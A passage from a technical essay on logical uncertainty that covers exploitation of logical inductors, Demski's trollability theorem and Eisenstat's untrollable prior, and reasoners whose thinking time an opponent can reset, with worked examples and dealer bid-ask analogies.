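The limit is tighter for a strategy that reinvests its winnings. Suppose a strategy starts with 1 and grows by 1% a day from bets that settle quickly. It could do this for at most 694 days, because another day would take it above 1,001, which the limit doesn't allow. A small but reliable mistake in the prices therefore cannot last two years if some strategy on the list finds it and reinvests.

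This protection doesn't cover an opponent whose strategy isn't on the list, who can still take 0.50 a day. The limit depends on the size of the stake, so someone who copied a listed strategy but risked a million at a time might win up to a billion. A reasoner that trades with real opponents would therefore also have to cap the size of those opponents' orders. The computation can still be slow, because even a short list of traders may bet on many sentences at once.

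### A market whose prices never change

In some cases the criterion is stricter than a rule against losing money. If a market's prices never change, anyone who buys a share and sells it back gets exactly what they paid. But a trader can still exploit such a market, in the technical sense, when the axioms leave enough questions open.

In an infinite list of yes-or-no questions whose answers the axioms don't constrain, the first m questions have 2^m possible strings of answers, exactly one of which is correct. The prices of these strings must therefore add up to 1, since otherwise a trader could buy or sell all of them every day and win without limit. So for each m, at least one string costs 2^(−m) or less.

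The trader works through all the strings, starting with the shortest. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends up to 1 on the next string. If the string has m answers, the trader buys

2^m / max(1, 2^m × price)

shares. This formula is continuous and avoids dividing by a price close to 0. If the price is at least 2^(−m), the shares cost exactly 1 in total. If it is lower, the trader buys 2^m shares for less than 1.

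The trader always gets its money back the next day, so it can never be down by more than 1. But when it reaches a cheap string of length m, it holds 2^m shares, and if that string is correct, it is ahead by at least 2^m − 1. That is 1,023 for a string of 10 answers and more than a million for 20. Its plausible values never fall below −1 and have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

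Yet the trader never makes any money. It resells its shares for what they cost, and the database never settles any of the strings, because the axioms leave every question open. The trader's only profit is what its shares would be worth on certain days if certain answers were correct.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also a fixed list. No program could compute the whole list for arithmetic, but the definition of exploitation still applies to it. A reasoner that used these prices from the first day would therefore fail the criterion, even though the prices are fully coherent and give every theorem a probability of 1. A logical inductor that stopped changing its prices on some later day would fail too, because its prices would differ from constant ones on only finitely many days. For this kind of theory, a logical inductor's prices approach their limits, but there is no day after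 which they all stay fixed, so the trader can't count on selling its shares for what it paid.

Counting profits in extremely unlikely worlds may seem to be a flaw in the criterion. With limiting prices, the trader's gains are unlimited only in worlds where no program could list the correct answers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list a sequence of answers, the limiting prices of its opening strings all exceed a single positive number. If that number is 0.01, the trader never holds more than 100 shares of a correct string, and its profit in that world never exceeds 99.

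But together, the remaining worlds are not negligible. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result implying that the limiting price of every string is at least some fixed fraction of the probability that fair coin tosses would give it, so the sequences that no program can list have a positive total probability. Ignoring only worlds with a total probability of 0 would therefore not make the constant market safe.

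Another possible change is to count a profit as unlimited only if it grows and stays large. The trader just described has large gains only on the rare days when it holds a correct string, so it would no longer count. But a different trader could buy one share each of longer and longer strings, always adding whichever answer is cheaper, and keep them all. The strings would cost at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and if all of them were correct, the shares would be worth 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit. (The trader would have to choose smoothly between answers of nearly equal price, which complicates the strategy but doesn't seem to defeat it.)

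Together, the two changes protect constant coherent prices. At such prices, every trade has an average value of 0 across the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. A trader with limited losses therefore can't have its value grow without bound in a set of worlds with positive probability, because that would raise the average above 0.

Defenders of the original criterion find the result puzzling but not damaging. They mainly care about methods that satisfy the criterion for every possible deductive process. A fixed list of prices suits only one set of axioms, and a reasoner that began with the right list would have foreknowledge instead of an ability to learn. They also report that a weaker criterion that permits constant prices would admit no additional methods among those that work for every deductive process, but they have not published a proof.

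If they are right, the stricter definition has little downside as a test of learning methods. It is still a poor guide to how much money a particular reasoner will lose. A reasoner can give away a billion on day 23 and still meet the criterion. A reasoner with constant coherent prices fails it, even though it loses nothing to the trader that exploits it.

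## An opponent who chooses the order in which proofs are shown

The opponent who moved the price of a claim about pi by choosing which true theorems to show would soon have run out of digits to exclude. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that an opponent faces no such limit against a reasoner that has a computable price for every sentence of arithmetic and conditionalizes on each theorem it sees. The opponent can drive the price of an undecided claim as far up or down as it likes, as many times as it likes, by choosing the order in which it shows true theorems. Demski, who proved this, calls such a reasoner trollable.

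### Lowering a price with a true statement

The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. It assumes that a program can compute every price as an exact fraction, that the prices obey the probability axioms for propositional logic, and that no theorem has a price of 0.

Let x be the claim whose price the opponent wants to lower, and let t be a theorem the reasoner hasn't seen yet. Because t is a theorem, the opponent can prove "x implies t" whatever x is. The table shows an example of what happens when the reasoner conditionalizes on this implication.

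| x | t | Probability before | Probability after seeing "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| true | false | 0.30 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| false | false | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The statement rules out only the second row, where x is true and t is false, and the price of x drops from 0.50 to 0.29. Proving t itself would also have ruled out the fourth row, where both are false, and the price would have dropped only to 0.44. The weaker statement lowers the price more because it removes only cases in which x is true.

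In general, the odds on x (its probability divided by the probability of "not x") change from P(x)/P(not x) to

P(x and t)/P(not x) = P(t | x) × P(x)/P(not x).

So if the reasoner assigns t a probability of at most 1/2 given x, seeing "x implies t" cuts the odds of x by at least half. Mathematicians sometimes react in a similar way. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd may become less confident in the axiom.

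### Why a suitable theorem always exists

The opponent needs a theorem that the reasoner finds doubtful given x, and there always is one. If there weren't, P(t | x) would be above 1/2 for every theorem t. Whenever the axioms refute a sentence c, "not c" is a theorem, so P(c | x) would be below 1/2. Anyone could then test any sentence s by computing P(s | x) and answering "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This test would give "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one.

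No program can do this, even if any answer is allowed for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences recursively inseparable. The proof uses the same trick as the program Q. For any such test, we can write a program that applies the test to the sentence "this program outputs 1" and then outputs whatever makes the test's answer wrong. The program always finishes, so the axioms prove or refute the sentence, and the test has failed.

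Therefore, some theorem t must have P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. The opponent can find one by going through the theorems in order and computing the reasoner's price for each.

To raise the price of x, the opponent lowers the price of "not x" in the same way. It finds a theorem t to which the reasoner assigns probability at most 1/2 given "not x", and proves "not x implies t". This at least halves the odds on "not x", so it at least doubles the odds on x.

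After each update, the reasoner's new prices satisfy the same assumptions as the old ones, so the opponent can repeat either move. To keep the price swinging forever, the opponent needs a claim that can't be proved or refuted, and a reasoner that gives probability 0 only to what the theorems so far rule out by propositional logic. But the method also works on claims that will eventually be proved or refuted. If x is provable, the opponent can push the price of x arbitrarily close to 0 before the proof appears.

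### Learning that a theorem has been proved

Demski had hoped that a reasoner would do better if it conditionalized on "t is provable" instead of on t. It would still infer t, because it would trust proofs. The opponent now targets the claim that x is irrefutable, that is, that no proof of "not x" exists.

Suppose the opponent shows the reasoner a proof of "x implies y". If x is refutable, the implication is provable anyway, so the proof rules out none of the cases where x is refutable. If x is irrefutable, y must be too, because refuting y would also refute x. By a similar argument about inseparable sentences, there is always a theorem y that the reasoner thinks is at most 1/2 likely to be irrefutable, given that x is. Seeing the proof then at least halves the odds that x is irrefutable. A reasoner that trusts proofs can't think x is more likely to be true than to be irrefutable, so the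 price of x eventually falls as well.

The change does protect some claims. The opponent can use this method to lower the price of x only while the reasoner thinks x might be refutable, and to raise it only while the reasoner thinks x might be provable. If the reasoner were certain that a conjecture was undecidable, the opponent could not move its price this way. However, there must be some undecidable claims for which the reasoner never rules out either possibility. If it eventually ruled out one possibility for every claim, a program could wait to see which one and so separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

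### From swings to money

An opponent that can move a price at will can make a round trip whenever it likes. Suppose x starts at even odds and each of the opponent's theorems changes the odds by exactly a factor of 2. Five halvings make the odds 1 to 32, which is a price of 1/33, or about 0.03. Ten doublings then make the odds 32 to 1, a price of about 0.97. (If a theorem changes the odds by more than this, the opponent may need more steps to come back, but it can keep going until it reaches the price it wants.)

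| After the opponent proves | Price of x | Trade | Opponent's cash | Shares held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five theorems that lower it | 0.03 | buys 1 | −0.03 | 1 |
| ten that raise it | 0.97 | sells 2 | +1.91 | −1 |
| ten that lower it | 0.03 | buys 2 | +1.85 | 1 |
| ten that raise it | 0.97 | sells 1 | +2.82 | 0 |

The opponent earns 31/33, or about 0.94, by buying a share at the bottom and selling it at the top. It earns the same amount by selling a share at the top and buying it back at the bottom. It never has more than 0.03 at risk. It ends with only cash, so it can spend its winnings even if nobody ever finds out whether x is true, whereas the trader that exploited a market of constant prices had only unrealized gains.

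### Why the reasoner does not expect the swings

These profits look impossible for a reasoner that conditionalizes, because its prices form a martingale under its own probabilities, so it can't expect its price to rise on average. Yet the opponent can raise that price from 0.03 to 0.97 whenever it chooses. Demski doesn't discuss this apparent conflict in the proof, but Doob's upcrossing inequality, a standard theorem about martingales, resolves it.

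Suppose the reasoner regards each of the opponent's statements as a question whose answer it is about to learn. Someone who buys a share whenever the price is at or below a, and sells when it reaches b, gains at least b − a on every completed rise. If the last rise never finishes, they lose at most a. The reasoner considers every one of these trades fair, so it expects the total gain to be 0. Therefore

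(b − a) × (expected number of rises) ≤ a.

With a = 1/33 and b = 32/33, the expected number of rises is at most 1/31, so the reasoner thinks even one is unlikely.

We can check this against the example. Before the opponent begins, x and "not x" each have a probability of 1/2. The first five statements each remove half of the remaining probability of x and none of the probability of "not x", which leaves 1/64 and 1/2. The next ten reduce "not x" to 1/2,048. So the reasoner's initial probability that all fifteen statements were true was

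1/64 + 1/2,048 = 33/2,048,

or about 1.6%. For the 35 statements in the whole table, it was about 0.0016%.

The opponent's first purchase therefore looked fair to the reasoner. The reasoner thought there was a 31/32 chance that one of the next ten statements would turn out false, which would show that x was false and lose the opponent 1/33. It thought there was a 1/32 chance that all ten would turn out true, which would raise the price of x and earn the opponent 31/33. The expected loss and the expected gain are equal. But the opponent had proofs of all ten statements, so it ran no risk.

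Martingale theory also implies that the reasoner should assign prior probability 1 to its price eventually settling. As the opponent keeps going, the prior probability of the sequence it chose tends to 0, so this guarantee doesn't cover that sequence.

This opponent uses logical information the reasoner lacks, like the bookie who had multiplied 37 by 43. But that bookie knew the answer to the question he was betting on, and he could profit only until the reasoner learned it too. The opponent who chooses proofs doesn't need to know anything about x itself and can profit from the same claim forever.

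### Why predicting the opponent does not help

A reasoner that keeps losing this way might try to predict the next theorem. If it is already 99% sure that a statement is true, seeing a proof of it will hardly change its other prices. A reasoner that is good at predicting sequences could become more confident in each successive statement.

Even small changes can drive the price of x to 0, if the product of all the factors by which the opponent multiplies the odds goes to 0. Suppose that, conditional on x, the reasoner gives the first statement a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on. It is 99% sure of the 99th statement, but by then the product is down to 1/100. The reasoner is safe only if its confidence approaches 1 fast enough to keep the product above some positive number.

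Demski showed that this is impossible even against a very simple opponent. The opponent lists the theorems of arithmetic, y_1, y_2, y_3, ..., in a fixed order, and proves "x implies y_1", then "x implies y_2", and so on. It doesn't look for theorems the reasoner doubts, and it doesn't need to know the reasoner's prices. The product of the factors is the probability, given x, that all of these theorems are true.

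If this probability were positive, then after some finite number of statements the reasoner would be more than 3/4 sure, given x, that all the remaining theorems were true. Its prices given x would then be above 3/4 for every provable sentence and below 1/4 for every refutable one. This would again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. So the product goes to 0, and the opponent can lower the price of x as far as it likes. It can then switch to "not x implies y_1" and continue with statements of that form until the price is high again.

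The reasoner may be unable to avoid exploitation even with far more computing power than this opponent. Demski sees three ways to avoid it: prices that no program can compute, prices that aren't coherent, or a method of prediction too weak to become certain of a consistent pattern. The reasoner could also prove the theorems itself before the opponent shows them, so that it learns nothing from seeing them. This works only if the reasoner's search isn't guided by what the opponent will do next.

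Even then, the reasoner's own search might happen to produce theorems in a bad order. Demski worries about this more than about opponents. A program exploring the consequences of x could by itself produce an ordinary list like "x implies y_1", "x implies y_2" and so on. A mathematician who spent a year on the consequences of a conjecture might come to doubt it only because these were the theorems she had looked for.

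### A prior that takes account of when it learned each theorem

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the problem, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents the construction. It gives every sentence A a positive weight μ(A), with the weights adding up to 1. We then draw sentences at random according to these weights, discarding any that contradicts the ones already kept by propositional logic. The price of A is the probability that A appears somewhere in the resulting infinite sequence.

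Demski had already proposed priors of this type. Eisenstat added the idea of treating the random sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns things. When the reasoner sees t as its seventh theorem, it conditionalizes on "the seventh sentence is t", not just on "t appears somewhere". Similarly, in the earlier example of lemmas about a digit of pi, the reasoner avoided a predictable rise in price by conditionalizing on having received a particular lemma.

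After any number of theorems, the reasoner expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw from the same weights, leaving out whatever the theorems so far contradict. If nothing has settled x yet, the next draw will be x with a probability of at least μ(x), and "not x" with a probability of at least μ(not x). The price of x therefore always satisfies

μ(x) ≤ price of x ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

If x and its negation have equal weights, the upper limit is 1 − μ(x). The opponent can prove as many statements of the form "x implies t" as it likes without getting past either limit.

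Under these limits, the price can still swing from 0.03 to 0.97 if both weights are 0.01. But it converges, whatever order the theorems arrive in. A reader of the original post supplied a short version of the proof. It starts with a finite set of sentences, including x, so large that all the sentences outside it together weigh less than 1/20 as much as x. Whatever theorems the reasoner has seen, the random process then has a more than 95% chance of settling x before it draws a sentence from outside the set. So apart from an error of less than 0.05, the price of x depends only on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in the set are still possible.

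A new theorem can rule out some of these combinations but can never restore one, so the remaining combinations change only finitely many times. After the last change, the price stays within a narrow range, which we can make as narrow as we like by choosing a larger set. The limiting price depends on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, but not on their order. If it sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution in which every theorem has probability 1.

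The argument also limits the number of large swings in advance, although neither version of the proof mentions this. A set of m sentences has at most 2^m combinations of truth values, and every large change in the price uses up at least one of them. With a weight of 0.01 for x, the set might need a hundred sentences or more, and 2^100 is too high a limit to be useful to anyone who has to pay for the swings.

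Another objection is that the limits on the price are loose for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the lower limit is below 0.01, and for most it is far below. One reader found it unnatural that a prior must favour a finite number of sentences, since arithmetic has infinite families of claims that differ only in a number. The convergence proof has a similar gap because it applies to one claim at a time. An opponent that pushes the price of one claim up and down and then moves on to another might never run out of claims.

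With this prior, the reasoner also learns very little from the proofs it sees. Suppose it has seen proofs that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each of the first million inputs. Its price for the same claim about the next input doesn't change unless propositional logic connects that claim to the earlier ones. The reasoner also never learns that an opponent is selecting the theorems, so after a thousand statements chosen to lower the price of x, it still expects the next one to be drawn at random.

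*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, by Appel, tries to add learning. Appel's prior also draws random programs, each of which must accept or reject a list of sentences within a time limit. For example, a program might reject any list that contradicts a certain calculator's output. The prior discards programs that run over time or reject theorems the reasoner has already seen, and the surviving programs influence which sentence comes next. The reasoner could then come to trust the calculator's answers before it could check them.

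Appel argues only informally that this works, and points out a conflict. The price of x can be computed in a known amount of time only if the process is nearly certain to produce either x or "not x" by some known point. But a reasoner that predicts well which theorems it will see might correctly expect to see neither for an astronomically long time.

### Reasoning about who selected the evidence

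The usual Bayesian advice about evidence is to consider how it was selected. A person who sees ten blue balls from a ball pit will conclude that most of the balls are blue if a friend picked them at random, but not if the friend was looking for blue ones. A reasoner could apply the same idea to proofs. If it expected the opponent to show it only evidence against x, seeing more of that evidence shouldn't lower its price for x much.

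Demski later found an obstacle to this as well. It involves a listener with computable, coherent prices both for mathematical claims and for what a speaker will say. The listener believes the speaker is honest, so it gives probability 0 to the speaker saying something false on any day. It also gives positive probability to the speaker reciting the theorems of arithmetic in a particular order forever.

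No listener can have all of these properties. Suppose the speaker recites the theorems. After enough of them, the listener will be more than 3/4 sure that the recital will continue forever. Every theorem is somewhere on the list, and the listener believes whatever the speaker will say, so it must already give every theorem a probability above 3/4 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/4. Its probabilities would then once again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. This happens even if the listener could work out each day's statement in advance, because the difficulty is in combining that prediction with the belief that the speaker is honest.

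Eisenstat's reasoner avoids this contradiction by being wrong about the speaker. It treats "A is true" and "the speaker will eventually say A" as equivalent, so it believes the speaker says only true things. But it is also certain that the speaker will eventually say either each sentence or its negation, so it gives probability 0 to a speaker who only recites theorems.

One reply to Demski's result attributes it to the definition of honesty, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. A learner might be able to compute the consequences of a weaker assumption, such as that whatever the speaker says in the next 1,000 steps is true. The reply proposes a learner that uses incomplete hypotheses, which predict some things and leave others open. One hypothesis might describe what the speaker will say, and another might be that old answers remain correct. The learner can use both without working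 out everything that follows from them together.

Demski accepts that this may be the best a limited reasoner can do, but finds it unsatisfying. The learner would act roughly as if the speaker were honest, yet it couldn't consider the simple possibility that the speaker is always honest. I think this matters less than it sounds if the aim is only to avoid losing money, since the learner could still get the right answer to every question the speaker is about to address.

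The problem also arises outside mathematics. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* describes a reader with two camps of news sources, each trying to persuade her. She knows both camps include reliable sources that report selected facts, but she doesn't know which sources these are. If either camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources not. Her opinions about the facts and about who is selecting them depend on each other.

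### Logical inductors and an opponent that watches the prices

Logical inductors avoid trolling in a different way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their prices converge for every deductive process, and the definition of a deductive process doesn't restrict the order in which theorems arrive. An opponent could add "x implies y_1", "x implies y_2" and so on to the database in any order, and the price of x would still converge.

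Demski's theorem doesn't apply to the reasoner, because the reasoner doesn't conditionalize a fixed prior. In the algorithm from the logical induction paper, a trader that profits from the early swings has more money to bet against the later ones. Its purchases hold the price up when the opponent tries to lower it. However, on any given day the prices may be incoherent or may change in a way that Lewis's bookie could exploit, which doesn't happen with a reasoner that conditionalizes.

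So far the opponent has had to choose the whole sequence of theorems in advance. An opponent who could see each day's prices before deciding what to prove next would be more dangerous. The convergence theorem isn't stated for such an opponent, but it still applies if the opponent is a computer program. The algorithm sets the prices for day n using only the theorems up to day n, and the opponent then chooses the theorems for day n + 1 using only the prices up to day n. A single program can therefore simulate both sides, one day at a time, and list all the theorems the opponent will ever show. That list is a computable, growing sequence of finite sets, so it is a deductive process, however long the program takes to produce each set.

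This requires an algorithm that reads the theorems as they arrive. A fixed table of prices that is a logical inductor for one deductive process might not be a logical inductor for the sequence of theorems an opponent chooses after seeing the table.

The formal theorem doesn't cover an opponent that might not follow any program, such as a human or one that tosses coins, but the proof still seems to work. The limit on the trading firm's gains holds in every world, whatever the database contains. The step that keeps each trader within its budget needs only the theorems that have already arrived. The deductive process seems to need to be computable only to show that one program can compute all the prices without receiving theorems from outside.

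The earlier limit on each trader's winnings also limits the number of swings. Suppose the trader that bets against swings between 0.03 and 0.97 is number 20 on the algorithm's list. It never risks more than 1, so its value stays below 3 × 2^21, or about 6.3 million. If it buys only below 0.10 and sells only above 0.90, it gains at least 0.80 per swing, so there can be at most about eight million swings. As with Eisenstat's prior, the limit is finite and known in advance, but an opponent could win a great deal before reaching it.

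An opponent that controls the proofs also has other ways to make money from a logical inductor. With much more computing power than the traders, it can profit from hard new claims without swinging any price, as the opponent with the digits of pi did. It can also withhold proofs. If it never proves a certain theorem, or anything that implies it by propositional logic, the theorem's price may settle well below 1. The convergence theorem, unlike Eisenstat's result, doesn't guarantee that the price of an undecidable claim will settle at the same value whatever the order of the proofs, so the opponent may be able to influence the final price by choosing what to show first.

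## An opponent who sets the thinking time

The clock or the user usually sets a chess program's thinking time. Programmers prepare for this with iterative deepening, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) covers. The program searches to a small depth, then repeatedly searches one step deeper, keeping the best move from its last complete search ready. Whoever chooses when to stop the search therefore determines which of these moves the program returns.

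The opponent who chose the proofs changed what the reasoner had learned. An opponent who sets the thinking time doesn't need to choose proofs, because the reasoner's price P_t(A) for a claim A also depends on the time budget t. Suppose the reasoner prices a claim at 0.4 after a second of thought and at 0.6 after an hour, and would give the same two prices if it started again. How much the opponent can make from the difference depends mainly on whether it can return the reasoner to the shorter thinking time.

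### When the clock only runs forward

If the reasoner remembers everything and the opponent can only let it think for longer, the opponent can buy a share at 0.4, wait an hour and sell it at 0.6. It can make this gain of 0.2 only once, because the reasoner will never quote its one-second price again. The opponent has only chosen which days to trade on. Traders in the logical induction criterion can already do this, since they can order nothing on any day they like. A logical inductor therefore needs no extra protection against an efficient opponent of this kind.

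Clever timing doesn't help on average either, as far as the reasoner can tell, if its prices have the martingale property. For example, an opponent might buy the pi claim at 0.5, sell at the halfway point if the price has risen to 0.8, and otherwise wait for the answer. Half the time it gains 0.3. The rest of the time the price has fallen to 0.2, so the opponent's average result is

0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3,

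which cancels the gain. Doob's optional stopping theorem extends this to every rule for choosing when to trade, provided that the opponent knows no more than the reasoner does.

The reasoner can also put an upper bound on how much it expects its price to move. For a martingale that starts at p and stays between 0 and 1, the expected sum of the squared changes is at most p(1 − p). If the price starts at 0.5, this bound is 0.25. A change of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum, so the reasoner expects at most about six changes of 0.2 or more, however long the opponent lets it think.

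### Turning the clock back

Suppose the opponent can reset the reasoner to its state after one second, with no memory of earlier trades. The opponent buys a share at 0.4, lets the reasoner think for an hour, sells the share back at 0.6, and resets the reasoner, which then offers a share at 0.4 again. A thousand round trips earn the opponent 200, with never more than 0.4 at stake. The opponent doesn't need to know any mathematics or find out whether the claim is true.

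The earlier standards of coherence don't rule this out. The one-second prices and the one-hour prices can each obey all the probability axioms. The martingale property can hold too, if after a second the reasoner thought that an hour's work was equally likely to take the price to 0.6 or to 0.2. On the first run the opponent doesn't know which price the hour's work will produce, but on every later run it does. The logical induction criterion doesn't apply, because it assumes that no day is repeated.

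Randomness in the reasoner's thinking makes it easier to exploit. If one hour-long run gives a price of 0.4 and another gives 0.6, the opponent can profit without changing the thinking time. It buys a share when a run gives the low price, resets the reasoner until a run gives the high one, and sells the share back.

An opponent without access to the reasoner's memory can get the same effect by trading with two copies, buying from one that has thought for a second and selling to one that has thought for an hour. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that users may run the same agent (the same source code) in many contexts at once. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats such copies as a single player who forgets things, since one copy doesn't know what another has just learned.

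Game theorists distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), a forgetful agent can't remember what happened in an earlier decision, but it can still follow different rules for its first and second decisions. An absent-minded agent can't remember whether it has already made a decision, so it has to use the same rule for both. A reset reasoner is absent-minded, so it can't plan to charge more the second time. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* makes a similar point about time, that an agent in exactly the same state at two moments can't know which moment it is in.

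Ordinary testing can put an agent in this position. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that institutions run AI agents in simulated environments before release. The agent may later act in the real world without knowing what it did in the simulation. Before the first real trade, someone who watched the simulation could already know that an hour of thinking moves the price to 0.6.

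These papers study games and decisions. No published work seems to cover a bookie who resets a reasoner in order to trade with it at its earlier prices, and the conditions derived below for buying and selling prices do not come from the literature.

### Buying at one price and selling at another

In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, the reasoner buys and sells at the same price. Real dealers buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Let b_t be what the reasoner will pay for a share after t steps of thinking, and a_t what it will charge for one. An opponent who buys at budget s and sells at budget t makes b_t − a_s on the round trip. If it can reset the reasoner, it can choose any two budgets in any order, so the reasoner is safe only if

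highest b_t at any budget ≤ lowest a_t at any budget.

If the highest price the reasoner will pay for a share at any thinking time exceeds the lowest price it will charge at any thinking time, the opponent can buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one, and repeat this forever. Otherwise, some number c from 0 to 1 lies between the two prices (or equals both), so the reasoner never pays more than c and never charges less. If each share is valued at c, none of the reasoner's trades loses money, however often the opponent resets it. The total value of its trades is then the average of its results if the claim is true and if it is false, with weights c and 1 − c. Because this average is never negative, no set of trades in this claim can lose the reasoner money in both cases.

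The table shows what happens if the reasoner adds the same margin on each side of 0.4 and 0.6.

| Margin on each side | Sells after a second at | Buys after an hour at | Opponent's gain per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A margin of 0.05 halves the opponent's gain per round trip, but the gains still add up if the opponent can repeat the trip endlessly. The reasoner needs a margin of 0.1 to eliminate the gain. After a second it then buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.5, and after an hour it buys at 0.5 and sells at 0.7. The margins at the two thinking times can differ, as long as they add up to at least 0.2. For example, the reasoner could both buy and sell at 0.6 after an hour if it sold at 0.6 after a second.

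This protection loses the reasoner some trades. Suppose each customer has their own estimate of what a share is worth, and will buy below it or sell above it. With a single price, everybody trades. With a gap of 0.2 between the two prices, a fifth of the customers don't trade if their estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half don't if the estimates are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. Some of the lost trades would have been good ones by the reasoner's own estimate. For example, after an hour it thinks a share is worth 0.6, but it won't pay 0.55.

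The reasoner needs a larger margin when its beliefs change more. If the price of the pi claim goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 1, the reasoner needs a margin of 0.25. Even after it has computed the digit and found a 7, it can't pay more than 0.75 for a share it knows is worth 1.

The reasoner also has to set its first margin before it knows how far thinking will move its price. It can still meet the condition if, after further thought, it never pays more than it charged at any smaller budget and never charges less than it offered to pay at any smaller budget. This requires no memory of earlier trades. A program that uses iterative deepening passes through all the smaller budgets on its way to a larger one, so it can recompute what it would have quoted. However, if it charged 0.6 in the first second, it can never pay more than 0.6, even for a proved theorem. To use what it learns later, it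 must start with such a wide gap between its buying and selling prices that almost nobody will trade.

Prices that are safe for each claim separately can be unsafe together. For example, a whole number divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, so exactly one of the three corresponding claims is true. The reasoner's estimates at three budgets are as follows.

| Budget | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
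|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One minute | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| One hour | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With a margin of 0.05, the reasoner never pays more than 0.35 for a share and never charges less than 0.35, so the opponent can't profit by trading back and forth in a single claim. But the opponent can sell the reasoner each share at the thinking budget where its estimate is highest, collect 1.05 for the three, and pay out 1. A margin of about 0.067 prevents this, because the highest buying prices then add up to 1. In general, to prevent such guaranteed profits, there must be a single coherent list of prices that lies between the reasoner's highest buying price and lowest selling price for every claim.

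### Remembering, or always thinking for the same time

A record that survives the reset is a cheaper defence. Once the reasoner has spent an hour on the claim and arrived at 0.6, it looks up that result and quotes 0.6 however much thinking time the opponent allows. The opponent makes 0.2 on the first round trip and nothing afterwards, and the reasoner needs no margin. Chess programs keep a similar record. As they deepen their search, they store results in a large cache called a transposition table, which *Learning to Play* recommends mainly because it makes the next search faster. If the table survived the reset, it would also stop a shallow search from overriding the result of a deeper one.

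Storing even one number would help. A reasoner that records only its total losses and refuses to trade once they reach 5 can make at most 25 round trips that lose 0.2 each.

Memory can make the difference between winning and losing in other games too. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the example of blackjack. The house expects to beat a player with poor recall in the long run, but under the rules casinos once used, a player who memorized the cards could expect to beat the house.

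The opponent must not be able to alter or erase the record, and all copies of the reasoner must share it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring treat an agent's memory as part of its environment, so the environment can change it. An opponent who can reset the reasoner may also be able to erase its records. There may also be good reasons not to keep records. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it knew about the patients it turned down.

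If the reasoner can't keep a record, it can fix its thinking time instead. For example, it could always think about this claim for exactly an hour before quoting a price. As long as its thinking involves no fresh randomness, it will then always quote 0.6, and the opponent will earn nothing from a round trip. The thinking time can differ between claims, as long as the opponent can't influence it.

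Limiting the reasoner to a fixed number of seconds would not be enough, because an opponent could slow the machine down by giving it other work. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measures his program's effort in search visits, the number of times it explores a line of play from the current position, partly so that background load doesn't change how much it searches. But with a fixed budget, the reasoner has no answer for anyone who can't wait, a problem iterative deepening was meant to solve.

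Neither a margin nor a fixed budget protects the reasoner from someone who knows the answer.

### Trading with an opponent that keeps thinking

An opponent can also pause the reasoner's thinking and use the time to work out whether the claim is true. It then buys or sells at the reasoner's price, like the bookie who had done the multiplication. This requires neither resets nor any change in the reasoner's price.

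Stock dealers have a similar problem, because some of their customers know more about a company than they do. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, modelled a dealer who trades one share at a time with customers he can't tell apart. Some have inside information, and others want to raise cash or invest their savings. They assumed that competition keeps the dealer's expected profit at zero, and showed that he must still set his selling price above his buying price, even if trading costs him nothing.

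Their dealer must not regret a trade after making it. He therefore sells at the price he will think correct once he knows that somebody wanted to buy. For a share that is worth 1 or 0, Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3*, derives formulas for both prices. Let p be the dealer's probability that the share is worth 1, and q the proportion of customers who know the answer. If the other customers are equally likely to buy or sell, the formulas become

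selling price = p(1 + q) / (1 − q + 2pq)

buying price = p(1 − q) / (1 + q − 2pq).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the dealer sells at 0.6 and buys at 0.4. Suppose there are 100 customers, and 20 of them know whether the claim is true. Of the other 80, 40 buy and 40 sell. If the claim is true, the informed customers all buy, which makes 60 buyers. If it is false, they all sell, which leaves 40 buyers. A purchase therefore favors the claim by 3 to 2, so the dealer's probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

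Each informed customer gains 0.4, for a total of 8, and the other 80 customers lose an average of 0.1 each, also a total of 8. The ordinary customers' losses therefore cover what the dealer loses through ignorance. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older statement of the principle, that a market maker survives only if he loses less to people with information than he gains from people who trade for other reasons.

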